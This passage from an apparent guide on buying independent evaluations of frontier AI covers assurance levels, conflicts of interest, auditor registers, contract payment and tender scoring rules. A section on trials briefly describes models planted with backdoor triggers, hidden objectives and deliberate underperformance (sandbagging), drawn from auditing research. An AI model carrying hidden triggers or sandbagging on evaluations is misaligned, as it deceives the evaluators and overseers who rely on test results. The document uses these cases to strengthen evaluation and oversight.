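The evaluator's records should be complete enough for another team to repeat the test from them alone. They should include full logs (with the failed runs), the prompts, the software versions and the scoring rules. Evaluators may not supply all this unless the contract requires it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports that developers had published that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on elicitation conditions and examples of the test material. Outside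 evaluators' reports have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had.

**Publication.** SecureBio lets developers read its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. A buyer can write the same terms into the contract and add a deadline, say 14 days, after which the evaluator may publish. The clause should also bind government buyers, because a report can be inconvenient for a minister too.

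### The four AI Assurance Levels

A buyer can start from the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) defined by Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the developer tells it |
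| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | That the areas it didn't sample are similar, and that nobody is actively deceiving it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
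| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Several million a year | Very little |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

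Most buyers will probably have to choose between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between policies and documents. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, interviews staff about what happens in practice, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It can therefore catch a developer that reports only its most flattering results. Neither level can reliably catch a developer that deliberately hides something.

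At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, so audits under the Illinois act, which the developer pays for, can't reach that level no matter how good they are.

Specifying "AAL-1" isn't enough by itself. A team of two working for three weeks and a team of six working for two months could both offer it, and the cheaper bid would look like better value. The levels also don't set a token budget or a number of attempts, so the buyer has to specify the stopping rule, the staff hours and the tests it wants.

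### AEF-1

While the assurance levels describe how deep an audit goes, AEF-1 describes the conditions an evaluator needs to work independently. The AI Evaluator Forum published this standard in December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally have access to its internals. The evaluator should also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

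A general standard can use words like "enough", but a contract needs numbers. Otherwise, a developer can give an evaluator five days and say that was enough, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may not object.

Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 is limited to assessing a particular evaluation by an evaluator that already has access. It doesn't cover whether the same evaluator could repeat the work next year, or whether somebody could withdraw the evaluator's computing credits in the meantime. A buyer that wants several years of comparable results should ask about both separately.

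SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, adds safeguards that other buyers could adopt. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on the rest, because a large difference suggests the developer has trained on the rest. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't see which tasks to train on.

### What to reject and what to score

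The buyer should divide its requirements into ones that a bid must meet and ones that earn points. A requirement should earn points only if exceeding the minimum is worth something to the buyer. Secure storage of model weights should be pass or fail, because security beyond the minimum won't help an evaluator find dangerous capabilities. A better plan for finding them is valuable however high the minimum is, so the plan should earn points.

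For a typical evaluation, pass/fail requirements would include secure data handling, no disqualifying conflict of interest, acceptance of the publication terms and a minimum result in a practical trial. The buyer would then score the remaining bidders on their test plan, their named staff's experience and how far their trial result exceeds the minimum. The buyer would decide separately how much weight to give each score and how to compare the scores with price.

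The buyer should not add more pass/fail requirements just because they look objective. A rule that bidders must have ten years' experience or €10 million in annual revenue would reject almost every specialist in frontier AI and leave the large consulting firms. The buyer should instead ask for experience with similar tests, and let a small evaluator bid with a partner that has the skill it lacks.

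The test plan deserves most of the buyer's attention, because the buyer can use it to compare bidders and later to hold the winner to what was agreed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator write down the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins. This plan then becomes the basis for access, bidding and payment. The evaluator can change the plan later if it records the reason, and its report must separate planned tests from those added along the way.

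### A trial with planted faults

An evaluator may write a good plan that it can't carry out. To test for this, the buyer can give each shortlisted bidder a model with faults the buyer has planted, such as a trigger phrase that makes the model write insecure code. The buyer then knows the right answer, which it almost never does in a real evaluation.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a thorough evaluator finds each fault nine times in ten and a quick one only twice in ten. The buyer plants five faults and passes anyone who finds at least four. A thorough evaluator passes 92% of the time (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵) and a quick one less than 1% of the time. A buyer who initially gave a bidder a 50% chance of being thorough can be 99% sure after a pass. The buyer would learn far less from reading ten of the bidder's clean reports.

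The trial must also include models with no planted faults, because otherwise a bidder could pass by calling everything dangerous.

Researchers have run exercises like this, though not to award contracts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and hadn't seen its training data, failed. A buyer should therefore give every bidder the same access in the trial, preferably the access the real job will have, or the trial may measure access instead of skill.

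Planted faults can also be too hard to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. If every bidder fails, the buyer can't tell which is better. The buyer should first test the faults on a few outside experts and choose a mix of easy and hard ones.

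A trial's biggest weakness is that bidders know they are in one. It shows what an evaluator can do when its best people are trying hard, so it protects against incompetence much better than against laziness after the award. Paying three bidders €20,000 each and spending €40,000 to prepare the models would also add €100,000 to the cost (all invented figures), which is hard to justify for a €150,000 contract but sensible for a three-year programme. A government institute could prepare the models once for many buyers, as long as it kept changing the faults so that bidders couldn't pass on the answers.

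Forensic laboratories already take proficiency tests of this kind, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest them for individual AI evaluators. An evaluator who passed one would not have to take a new trial for every tender.

### What a declaration of interests can miss

Every bidder should declare its conflicts of interest, but a declaration covers only what the buyer asks about. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with Raggedy Ann and Andy, siblings who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary.

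Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would allow many conflicts of interest. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard is lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

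The buyer can easily close most of these gaps by asking better questions. It can ask about the past two years instead of today, about close relatives, and about the investments of any donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of the evaluator's budget. It can also require the evaluator to update its answers during the contract, since Andy's job offer arrived after the work began.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may be hoping for access to the next model. This objection is harder to answer because a declaration can't remove that hope. The buyer instead has to secure access for a fixed term, so that it no longer depends on the developer's discretion.

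A conflict-of-interest clause can also be too narrow if it covers only the company under evaluation. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that the European Commission's consultants on its code of practice for general-purpose AI had business ties to the industry. A consultant with no stake in any particular provision of such a code can still want to stay on good terms with the companies that must follow it. The buyer should therefore ask bidders about their business with every company that has an interest in the result.

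Buyers should disqualify bidders for some conflicts of interest and only require public disclosure of others. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes fairly strict conditions. These evaluators shouldn't belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. The condition on other business could rule out many big consulting firms, which tend to have AI companies as clients or partners. Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, one of the biggest of these firms, on the day the letter came out.

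A narrow cooling-off period is enough for people who used to work at a developer. The buyer can keep them off tests of their former employer for a year or two and let them work on tests of other developers.

### Registers and licences

A buyer might be able to skip some of this work if a state has already screened evaluators. California passed two laws for this purpose in September 2026. One of these, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an organisation as an "independent verification organization" if it demonstrates "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Designations are due by 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation.

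The companion law, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must give the agency certain information, pay an annual fee and show their registration number in their advertising. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

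AB 1405 also regulates auditors' conduct. An auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law, and may not punish an employee for whistleblowing. It may not look for or negotiate a job with the company during the audit, which would have stopped Raggedy Andy. It also may not take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. (Licensed accountants, who answer to their own state board, can be exempt from some of these rules.)

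An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law has neither ban, so an auditor can ask the company for a job right after signing the report, unless the buyer's contract forbids it.

Registration without standards is not evidence that an auditor does good work, and the legislature's summary of AB 1405 mentions no exam or minimum standard of testing. A registration number shows that the state knows who the auditor is, although it may look like an endorsement in an advertisement. Even formal certification can mean little, since Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified and many still reported false readings. A register is still useful because it makes a bad auditor easier to trace and put out of business. A buyer should treat registration as a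 pass/fail requirement where the law demands it and award no points for it.

Designation under SB 813 could be worth more, because the agency has to judge expertise and methods. Its value will depend on whether the agency can hire people able to do that. A bill introduced in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete, a provision California might copy. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would make careless work less risky for them, so the scheme would need strict inspection to compensate.

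Evaluators would not need a licence under a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Licensing does have risks. A slow agency could keep good new teams out of a market that badly needs them, and existing evaluators would have every reason to lobby for difficult entry requirements. But without licences, whoever hires the evaluator has to do all the screening. A government buyer might manage well enough with a planted-fault trial, while a developer that is reluctant to be evaluated has no reason to screen out lenient evaluators.

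Accreditation, in which an expert body confirms that a laboratory can competently perform specified tests, would be more informative than a register. Brundage and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) both propose an accreditation scheme for AI. Until one is running, a tender that requires accreditation will favour firms with certificates for something else, such as auditing how a company manages its AI projects. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want certificates to cover specific kinds of work and evaluators to keep them only if they perform well.

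### Fixed price or payment for cost

Once the buyer knows what it wants, it has to decide how to pay. With a fixed price, the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The alternative is cost reimbursement, where the buyer pays for the evaluator's hours and computing, usually plus a profit margin.

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) compares fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in construction. Earlier theorists had mostly studied how to get a contractor to reveal its costs. Bajari and Tadelis thought the bigger problem was often that neither side knew in advance what the work would require. A fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to save money, but the buyer has to negotiate every change to the plan with a contractor it can no longer easily replace. A buyer who pays the contractor's costs can change the plan with much less argument, but the contractor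 has little reason to economise.

A simplified version of the choice fits on one line. A fixed price is better if

s > p × m

where s is the money that a fixed price saves through thrift, p is the chance that the plan has to change, and m is the extra cost of renegotiating a fixed-price contract, including delay. If s is €60,000 and m is €200,000, the buyer should choose a fixed price only if the chance of a change is below 30%.

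The buyer can lower p by writing a more complete specification, but that also costs money, and it costs more when the job is complicated. Bajari and Tadelis therefore predict that buyers will use detailed designs and fixed prices for simple projects, and less detailed designs and cost reimbursement for complex ones.

Frontier AI evaluations are usually complex in this sense. The developer may replace the model with a better version halfway through a six-week evaluation. Brundage and colleagues write that smaller changes, such as a new tool, a looser filter or a different safety classifier, can also materially alter the risk, and they warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues propose attaching each finding to one version of the model and requiring a new assessment when the developer updates it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes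 that it may also be difficult to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need.

Under a simple fixed-price contract, the evaluator will want to finish testing the old version, because new tests would reduce its profit. A developer in a hurry to release the model may be happy with that. The evaluator could also demand a very high price for the extra work, since nobody else can start from nothing and finish in three weeks.

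A fixed price for the search itself also creates a risk of moral hazard, because part of the saving counted in s may come from searching less. Under the stopping rule described earlier, an evaluator on a fixed price could gain up to €120,000 by making the score seem to level off at once, for instance by not trying very hard with the larger budgets. If the buyer reimburses the computing costs, the evaluator no longer has this incentive.

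Payment by the hour has the opposite fault, because an evaluator can work slowly or bill for hours spent on something else. The buyer can limit this with a price ceiling, named staff and the right to inspect time records. To cheat, the evaluator then has to falsify documents, which is riskier than putting in a little less effort.

### Auction or negotiation

Complexity also affects how the buyer should choose its supplier. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied private building contracts in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. The buyers could choose any method. They negotiated almost half of the contracts instead of auctioning them, and were more likely to negotiate when the project was complex. The study concludes that auctions do poorly when the design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions also discourage contractors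 from telling the buyer about flaws in the plans, since a contractor that spots a flaw can bid low and charge for the correction later.

All these conditions apply to frontier AI evaluation. There are few bidders, the design is never complete, and evaluators usually know more about testing than the buyer does. An evaluator that realises the proposed test will miss the main danger should have a reason to say so before signing the contract.

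But the California data don't show how the methods buyers rejected would have turned out. Those buyers were also spending their own money and wanted a sound building. An official who negotiates with a single evaluator may be favouring a friend, and a developer who does so may be seeking leniency. GAO also found that American public bodies got better audits when they had looked for at least two firms, which is another reason to keep some competition.

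A good compromise is for the buyer to ask for outline plans, shortlist two or three evaluators and discuss the specification with each of them. The buyer then sends the improved specification to the whole shortlist and asks for final bids. It must take care not to reveal one bidder's ideas to the others without permission, or bidders will be reluctant to offer them. When the law requires a developer to be audited, it would be safer for a regulator or another independent body to run these discussions.

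### Splitting the fee

The buyer doesn't have to choose one form of payment for the whole contract. Some parts of an evaluation are predictable and others aren't.

| Part of the work | Form of payment |
|---|---|
| Running agreed tests on a named model version | Fixed fee |
| Repeating those tests on a new version | Fixed fee per version, agreed in advance |
| Computing for elicitation | Actual cost, up to a ceiling |
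| Open-ended search and reading transcripts | Hourly rates for named staff, up to a ceiling |
| Adapting to new tools or safeguards | The same hourly rates, after the buyer approves the change |
| Writing the report | Fixed fee |

Agreeing on the price of a repeat evaluation in advance removes the evaluator's bargaining power when the model changes. The contract should also define what counts as a new version and require the developer to announce one, because the evaluator may otherwise find out late. If an independent buyer charges the developer for repeats, the developer has a reason to send a nearly finished model the first time.

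No part of the payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. An evaluator promised a €50,000 bonus for a clean report risks losing it by following up a worrying result. A bonus for finding danger isn't much better, since it rewards exaggeration and makes honest clean reports less profitable. SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs on some projects and takes no money on others, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

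Less obvious terms can have the same effect as a bonus. If the last instalment is due when the developer "accepts" the report, the developer can refuse until the wording suits it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend paying on milestones instead, such as delivery of the plan, logs and report. The buyer can check each against a list of required contents, whether or not it likes the conclusion.

The evaluator should also get its full fee if it concludes, with good support, that the evidence was insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues want this conclusion to count as a valid result so that a developer can't gain by withholding information. If the developer supplies the model late or cancels the release, the contract should still pay for the staff time the evaluator had reserved. Otherwise, a small evaluator that can't afford a month without income will be tempted to reach a firm conclusion from whatever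 it was allowed to see.

The buyer can still reward accuracy if it already knows the right answer. It could plant a few faults in the real evaluation and pay the evaluator a bonus for each one it reports. The evaluator would then earn more by searching harder, but its pay would not depend on whether it called the developer's model safe or dangerous.

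## Scoring quality against price

A buyer of an open-ended evaluation has to weigh quality against price. Buyers usually do this with a scoring rule, a published formula that combines the two into one number, and the bid with the highest number wins. The details of the formula matter because two reasonable-looking rules can produce different winners from the same bids.

### How a scoring rule shapes the bids

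Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, worked out how suppliers respond when they bid on quality and price together. In the simplest version, a bid's score is

s(q) − p

where q is the quality the bidder promises, s(q) is the money value that the rule gives to that quality, and p is the price. Suppose an evaluator needs a score of S to win. It can charge p = s(q) − S, and if the work costs it c(q), its profit is s(q) − S − c(q). The evaluator can't change S, so it should choose the quality that makes s(q) − c(q) as large as possible. Tougher competition raises S and therefore lowers the price, but it doesn't change the quality that the evaluator offers.

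If s(q) equals what quality is worth to the buyer, each evaluator will add quality until further improvement would cost more than it is worth. However, Che found that the buyer can often do better by rewarding quality at slightly less than its worth.

An example with invented figures shows why. Each quality point is worth €20,000 to the buyer. Delivering quality q costs one evaluator €125 × q² and a less efficient rival €160 × q², so each extra point costs more than the last. The evaluator with the best score wins, but its price rises until its score equals the rival's.

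| Value of a point in the rule | Winner's quality | Price | Winner's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 80 | €975,000 | €175,000 | €625,000 |
| €18,000 | 72 | €790,000 | €142,000 | €650,000 |
| €12,000 | 48 | €351,000 | €63,000 | €609,000 |

The efficient evaluator's advantage over its rival grows with the amount of quality it supplies, and it keeps that advantage as profit. If the buyer scores quality at €18,000 a point, the evaluator supplies slightly less than the ideal amount. This wastes €8,000 but cuts the evaluator's profit by €33,000, so the buyer gains €25,000. At €12,000 a point, the buyer understates the value of quality by too much and would have done better to score it at its true value.

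Shading the rule gains only 4% here, and to find the right amount the buyer has to know roughly what the work costs different evaluators. Few buyers of AI evaluations know that, so scoring quality at its true value is a safer starting point. The buyer also has to stick to the rule after seeing the bids, even if it would then prefer a better, more expensive bid. Public buyers are usually bound by their published rule. According to *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008), a private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and let a third party check that it followed the rule.

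### Scoring compared with other methods

Asker and Cantillon extended the theory to suppliers that differ in more than one way. One evaluator may have high fixed costs, such as a secure laboratory, but run extra tests cheaply, while another has low fixed costs but expensive extra tests. They compared three alternatives with a scoring auction that uses the buyer's true values.

The first is to set a minimum quality and take the lowest price. On average this leaves the buyer worse off, because everyone offers exactly the minimum. In the example above, the buyer would gain €576,000 with a minimum of 80 and €600,000 with a minimum of 50. A minimum of 62.5 would match the €625,000 from truthful scoring, but the buyer would need to know the rival's costs to find that number.

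In a beauty contest, bidders know that the buyer cares about quality but don't know how much. Each makes a single offer, so they have to guess what the buyer wants, and some guess wrong. If the buyer lets them improve their offers over many rounds, the guesses stop mattering and the result is as good as with scoring. Scoring is better when there is one round of sealed bids and the winner only has to match the runner-up.

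A menu auction asks each bidder for a list of prices at different quality levels. In some formats it does as well as a scoring auction. In the most familiar format, where the buyer pays the winner's bid, some buyers would prefer the menu. A menu could suit a buyer that struggles to value quality in advance. The buyer might ask for one price with 10 million tokens per attempt and another with 100 million. But each extra option takes evaluators time to prepare, and small evaluators may not have that time.

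Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, measured how close a scoring auction comes to the best possible buying procedure. Their baseline was an auction that gives the contract to the most efficient supplier. In their simulations, the best scoring auction captured on average over two thirds of the extra benefit a buyer could get by replacing the baseline with the best possible procedure. Bargaining with suppliers one at a time often did worse than the baseline.

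This result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to negotiate complex contracts. Bargaining in this model is unusually weak because the buyer can't return to a supplier once talks break down. When Asker and Cantillon let the buyer go back to one supplier at the end, bargaining could do much better. The model also assumes a complete specification. A buyer who first discusses the specification with a shortlist of suppliers and then scores their final bids gets some of the benefits of both negotiation and scoring.

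All these results assume that the buyer can check the quality of what the winner delivers and hold the winner to its bid. The buyer should therefore score only things it can verify before the award, such as a bidder's result in a trial with planted faults, or enforce afterwards, such as the hours worked by named staff.

If buyers award points for what is easy to count, evaluators may put less effort into what isn't. For example, an evaluator that earns a point for every ten test tasks will offer many easy ones. It is safer to have experts in the field score the test plan as a whole.

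### How a hopeless bid can pick the winner

Many tenders give quality and price a percentage each instead of using a rule like Che's. The cheapest bid gets full price points, and the others get points in inverse proportion to their price. Suppose quality counts for 60% and price for 40%, so each bid's price points are 40 × lowest price / bid price. Two serious evaluators, A and B, bid against a dud, D.

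| Bid | Quality | Price | Quality points | Price points | Total | Total if D hadn't bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | €900,000 | 54.0 | 13.3 | **67.3** | 85.1 |
| B | 80 | €700,000 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 65.1 | **88.0** |
| D | 30 | €300,000 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 58.0 | – |

A wins, but B would have won if D had not bid. Nothing about A or B has changed, and D had no chance of winning the contract either way.

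D's bid matters because the formula scores the other prices against the lowest one, which is D's. Compared with €300,000, bids of €700,000 and €900,000 both score low on price, and only 3.8 points separate them. Without D, the gap is 8.9 points. A quality point is therefore worth €31,500 when D bids and €13,500 when it doesn't, and the buyer chose neither figure. The formula also gives a bidding ring a reason to plant a bid that has no chance of winning.

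One fix is to set a quality threshold. The buyer scores quality first, rejects every bid below, say, 60, and only then opens the prices of the rest. D is rejected with its price unopened, and B wins. The order matters because a buyer who has already seen D's price may be tempted to give D a few more quality points.

The threshold must be high enough to exclude such bids. If it had been 50, a newcomer with a quality score of exactly 50 and a price of €450,000 would have scored 70.0, and A would have beaten B by 74.0 to 73.7. The newcomer would again have lost, but its bid would have determined which of the other two won.

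The other fix is to return to a rule like Che's and give each quality point a fixed money value. A offers ten more points than B for €200,000 more, so A wins if a point is worth more than €20,000 and B wins if it is worth less. At €15,000 a point, A scores 90 × 15,000 − 900,000 = €450,000 and B scores 80 × 15,000 − 700,000 = €500,000. D scores €150,000, and its bid doesn't change the other scores.

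American highway departments have used this kind of rule for decades. In "A+B bidding", a contractor bids a price and a number of days, and the department adds a fixed amount to the price for each day, to reflect the time drivers lose to roadworks. Asker and Cantillon report that 38 states were using it for large, time-critical projects by 2003.

A better search for dangerous capabilities is harder to price than a day of traffic jams, but the buyer can write down its reasoning. Suppose it thinks the model has a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous capability, that missing it would cost €50 million, and that ten more quality points would raise the chance of finding it by four percentage points. Those ten points are worth 0.1 × 0.04 × €50 million = €200,000, or €20,000 each. If a miss would cost €100 million, each point is worth €40,000 and A should win comfortably.

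Nobody can know these numbers precisely, but a buyer who writes "60% quality" into a tender is making the same guess without seeing what it implies.

Using both repairs is sensible because D still beats B if the fixed value is below €8,000 a point, while a threshold rules D out whatever the value. If the law or the buyer's own rules require percentages, the buyer can instead measure each price against a fixed amount, such as its own cost estimate, so that no bid affects another's points.

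### When 70% for quality isn't 70%

The published weight for quality sets how many points are available for it, but its effect on the result depends on how far apart the bidders' quality marks are.

Suppose a tender weights quality at 70% and price at 30%, with the same price formula as before. Out of politeness, the markers give every competent bid about 80 for quality.

| Bid | Quality mark | Price | Quality points | Price points | Total |
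|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82 | €700,000 | 57.4 | 21.4 | 78.8 |
| Y | 80 | €600,000 | 56.0 | 25.0 | 81.0 |
| Z | 78 | €500,000 | 54.6 | 30.0 | **84.6** |

The lowest-quality bid wins because it is cheapest. The best and worst bids differ by only 2.8 points on quality but by 8.6 on price, so price accounts for about three quarters of the spread.

If the three bids are almost equally good, price should decide. The problem is when markers give similar scores to bids that differ in quality. If the markers had used the whole scale and given X 90, Y 70 and Z 45 for quality, X would have won with 84.4 against 74.0 for Y and 61.5 for Z.

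Quality scores often bunch together because of the criteria. If half the quality points go to things every serious bidder has, such as a data protection policy, only the other half can separate the bidders. Such requirements should be pass or fail. For the remaining criteria, the buyer can describe in advance what earns a 30, a 60 and a 90. A test plan might earn a 30 for rerunning public benchmarks, a 60 for adding private tasks and attempts to improve the model's score, and a 90 for also explaining how the evaluators would detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

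Stretching the marks afterwards, so that the best bid gets 100 and the worst gets 0, is a poor way to fix bunching. In the table above, it would give X 91.4, Y 60.0 and Z 30.0. X would beat Y by 31.4 points on a difference of two marks, which could easily be chance. Stretching also makes every mark depend on who else bid, which brings back the problem with D.

Before publishing a tender, the buyer should test the scoring formula on a few imaginary bids, including a poor one, an excellent but expensive one and several with almost equal marks. This takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and changing the formula after publication would upset bidders.

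### Cleaning contracts in Sweden

Swedish municipalities offer some evidence on what changes when buyers must commit to a scoring rule. In the 1990s, the law let them choose the "most economically advantageous" bid for cleaning schools and other buildings without saying how they would judge bids. In *Politics and procurement*, Hyytinen, Lundberg and Toivanen (2009) studied 131 of these procurements from 1990 to 1998 and found no explicit scoring rules. The lowest bidder lost 58% of the time, and in those cases the municipality paid on average 43% more than the lowest bid.

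Cleaning firms provide much the same service, so it is unclear what the municipalities got for the extra money. At least one public-sector lawyer recommended leaving the criteria unranked because this "increases the possibility of being able to choose the contractor". Politics also seems to have mattered, since the lowest bidder lost 62% of the time under right-wing councils and 50% under left-wing ones.

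A stricter law later required municipalities to use either the lowest price or a scoring rule with explicit criteria. *Design of public procurement auctions* (Hyytinen, Lundberg and Toivanen, 2018) found that the contracts cost about the same as before. Under the old law, municipalities had favoured their own in-house cleaning departments, and outside firms had bid low to overcome the handicap. Once the favouritism declined, those firms no longer had to bid so low, and their higher bids cancelled out the saving from accepting low bids more often.

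The number of bidders greatly affected the cost. That number didn't change under the new law, but Hyytinen and colleagues estimate that it would have fallen if the municipalities hadn't also adjusted what they put out to tender. This matters to buyers of AI evaluations because a complicated scoring rule with long forms may put off small evaluators. No weighting of quality against price can make up for a lack of bidders, which was a problem in England's 2022 tender for local-authority auditors.

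The Swedish study suggests that a buyer shouldn't adopt an explicit scoring rule in the hope of lower prices. The better reason to adopt one is that bidders then know what to offer and outsiders can check why the winner won. The study can't show whether scoring improves quality, since it covers cleaning, which was chosen because its quality hardly varies.

### China's rules for hiring auditors

China has gone further than most countries in telling buyers how to score bids. In May 2023 its finance ministry announced rules on how state-owned enterprises and listed companies must choose their financial auditors. Zhang (2023) reported in *Auditing rule to boost SOEs, listed firms* that the rules were meant to improve audits and make competition between accounting firms fairer.

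*国有企业、上市公司选聘会计师事务所管理办法* (roughly, "Measures for the selection of accounting firms by state-owned enterprises and listed companies") requires companies to give at least 40% of the points to a firm's quality management and at most 15% to its price. The remaining points go to factors such as the firm's past record, work plan, staff, information security and ability to bear risk.

The price formula is unusual. The company takes the average of all valid bids as a benchmark and awards

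(1 − |benchmark − price| / benchmark) × price weight

A bid 10% below the average therefore earns as many points as one 10% above it. In the tender with A, B and D, the average is €633,000. With a price weight of 15, B gets 13.4 points, A gets 8.7 and D, the cheapest, gets 7.1. If quality made up the other 85%, A would win with 85.2 points in total, against 81.4 for B and 32.6 for D.

This removes most of the reward for a very low bid, which is useful where firms win audits by low-balling. In 2024 the body that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises (国务院国资委) applied the same formula and 15% cap to firms that value assets in major deals, in its *关于优化中央企业资产评估管理有关事项的通知*.

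But, like Italy's average-bid auctions, the formula penalises efficient firms and gives bidders a reason to ask each other what they will charge. The average still depends on bids that have no chance of winning. If D doesn't bid, the benchmark rises to €800,000 and A and B get the same 13.1 points for price. Price carries so little weight here that the winner doesn't change, but it could in a closer contest.

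A buyer of AI evaluations should be careful about copying the 40%. It mostly rewards the firm's internal procedures, such as how it settles disagreements between its staff, reviews its own projects and corrects weaknesses, rather than the quality of the proposed audit. Those procedures are worth having, and a company can check them on paper. But a large consulting firm will have more of them written down than six excellent researchers who have spent three years breaking models. For AI, the test plan and the trial result should get most of these points.

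The companies being audited still run the selection, usually through a board committee. When 85% of the points depend on a company's own judgement, a company that wants a lenient auditor has more freedom to choose one. However, the rules let the state agency that owns an enterprise choose the auditor directly, which would take that judgement away from the managers.

### The European Commission's proposal

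The European Union is also moving away from price-only awards. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's three main public procurement directives. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* says quality would have to make up at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could still award on price alone if the specification or contract terms ensured enough quality. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), calls this "comply or explain".

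These minimums are low for an AI evaluation. In the tender with A, B and D, D would have won if quality had counted for 30%, with 79.0 points against 54.0 for B and 50.3 for A. At 50%, D would still have won, with 65.0 points against 61.7 for A and 61.4 for B. A buyer could comply with the new law and still hire the worst evaluator, unless it also set a threshold or used a different price formula.

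The minimums may not apply to many AI evaluations anyway, because the proposal leaves out contracts purely for research and development services. These would come under a separate law, the European Innovation Act. An earlier draft, which circulated with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, listed "test and evaluation" among the excluded research services in its Article 80. An open-ended search for new dangerous capabilities looks like research, whereas a yearly check of whether a developer follows its own safety policy probably doesn't. A national buyer would have to decide which it was purchasing before it chose a procedure. (The Commission's own purchases, such as the AI Office's tender, follow the EU's financial rules instead.)

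Other parts of the proposal may matter more to small evaluators. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that buyers could no longer require bidders to have worked for the public sector before, or to have a turnover of more than half the contract's estimated value, unless the contract's complexity justified it.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal review board criticised the quality weights in April and approved the proposal only "with reservations" in June. The firm expects the weights to change mainly small purchases, because buyers of large contracts typically score quality already.

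### Points that officials can give to friends

Anyone can check which of two prices is lower, but a quality score is an official's opinion, and that official may have a friend among the bidders or have taken a bribe. The more weight a tender gives to quality, the more a bidder can gain by influencing the score.

*Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models an official who scores quality for the buyer and will inflate a firm's score in return for a bribe. The better firm still wins if the official can inflate scores only a little, but if he can inflate them a lot, it would have to pay too much to be sure of winning and sometimes loses. The buyer does best to give quality less weight than it deserves.

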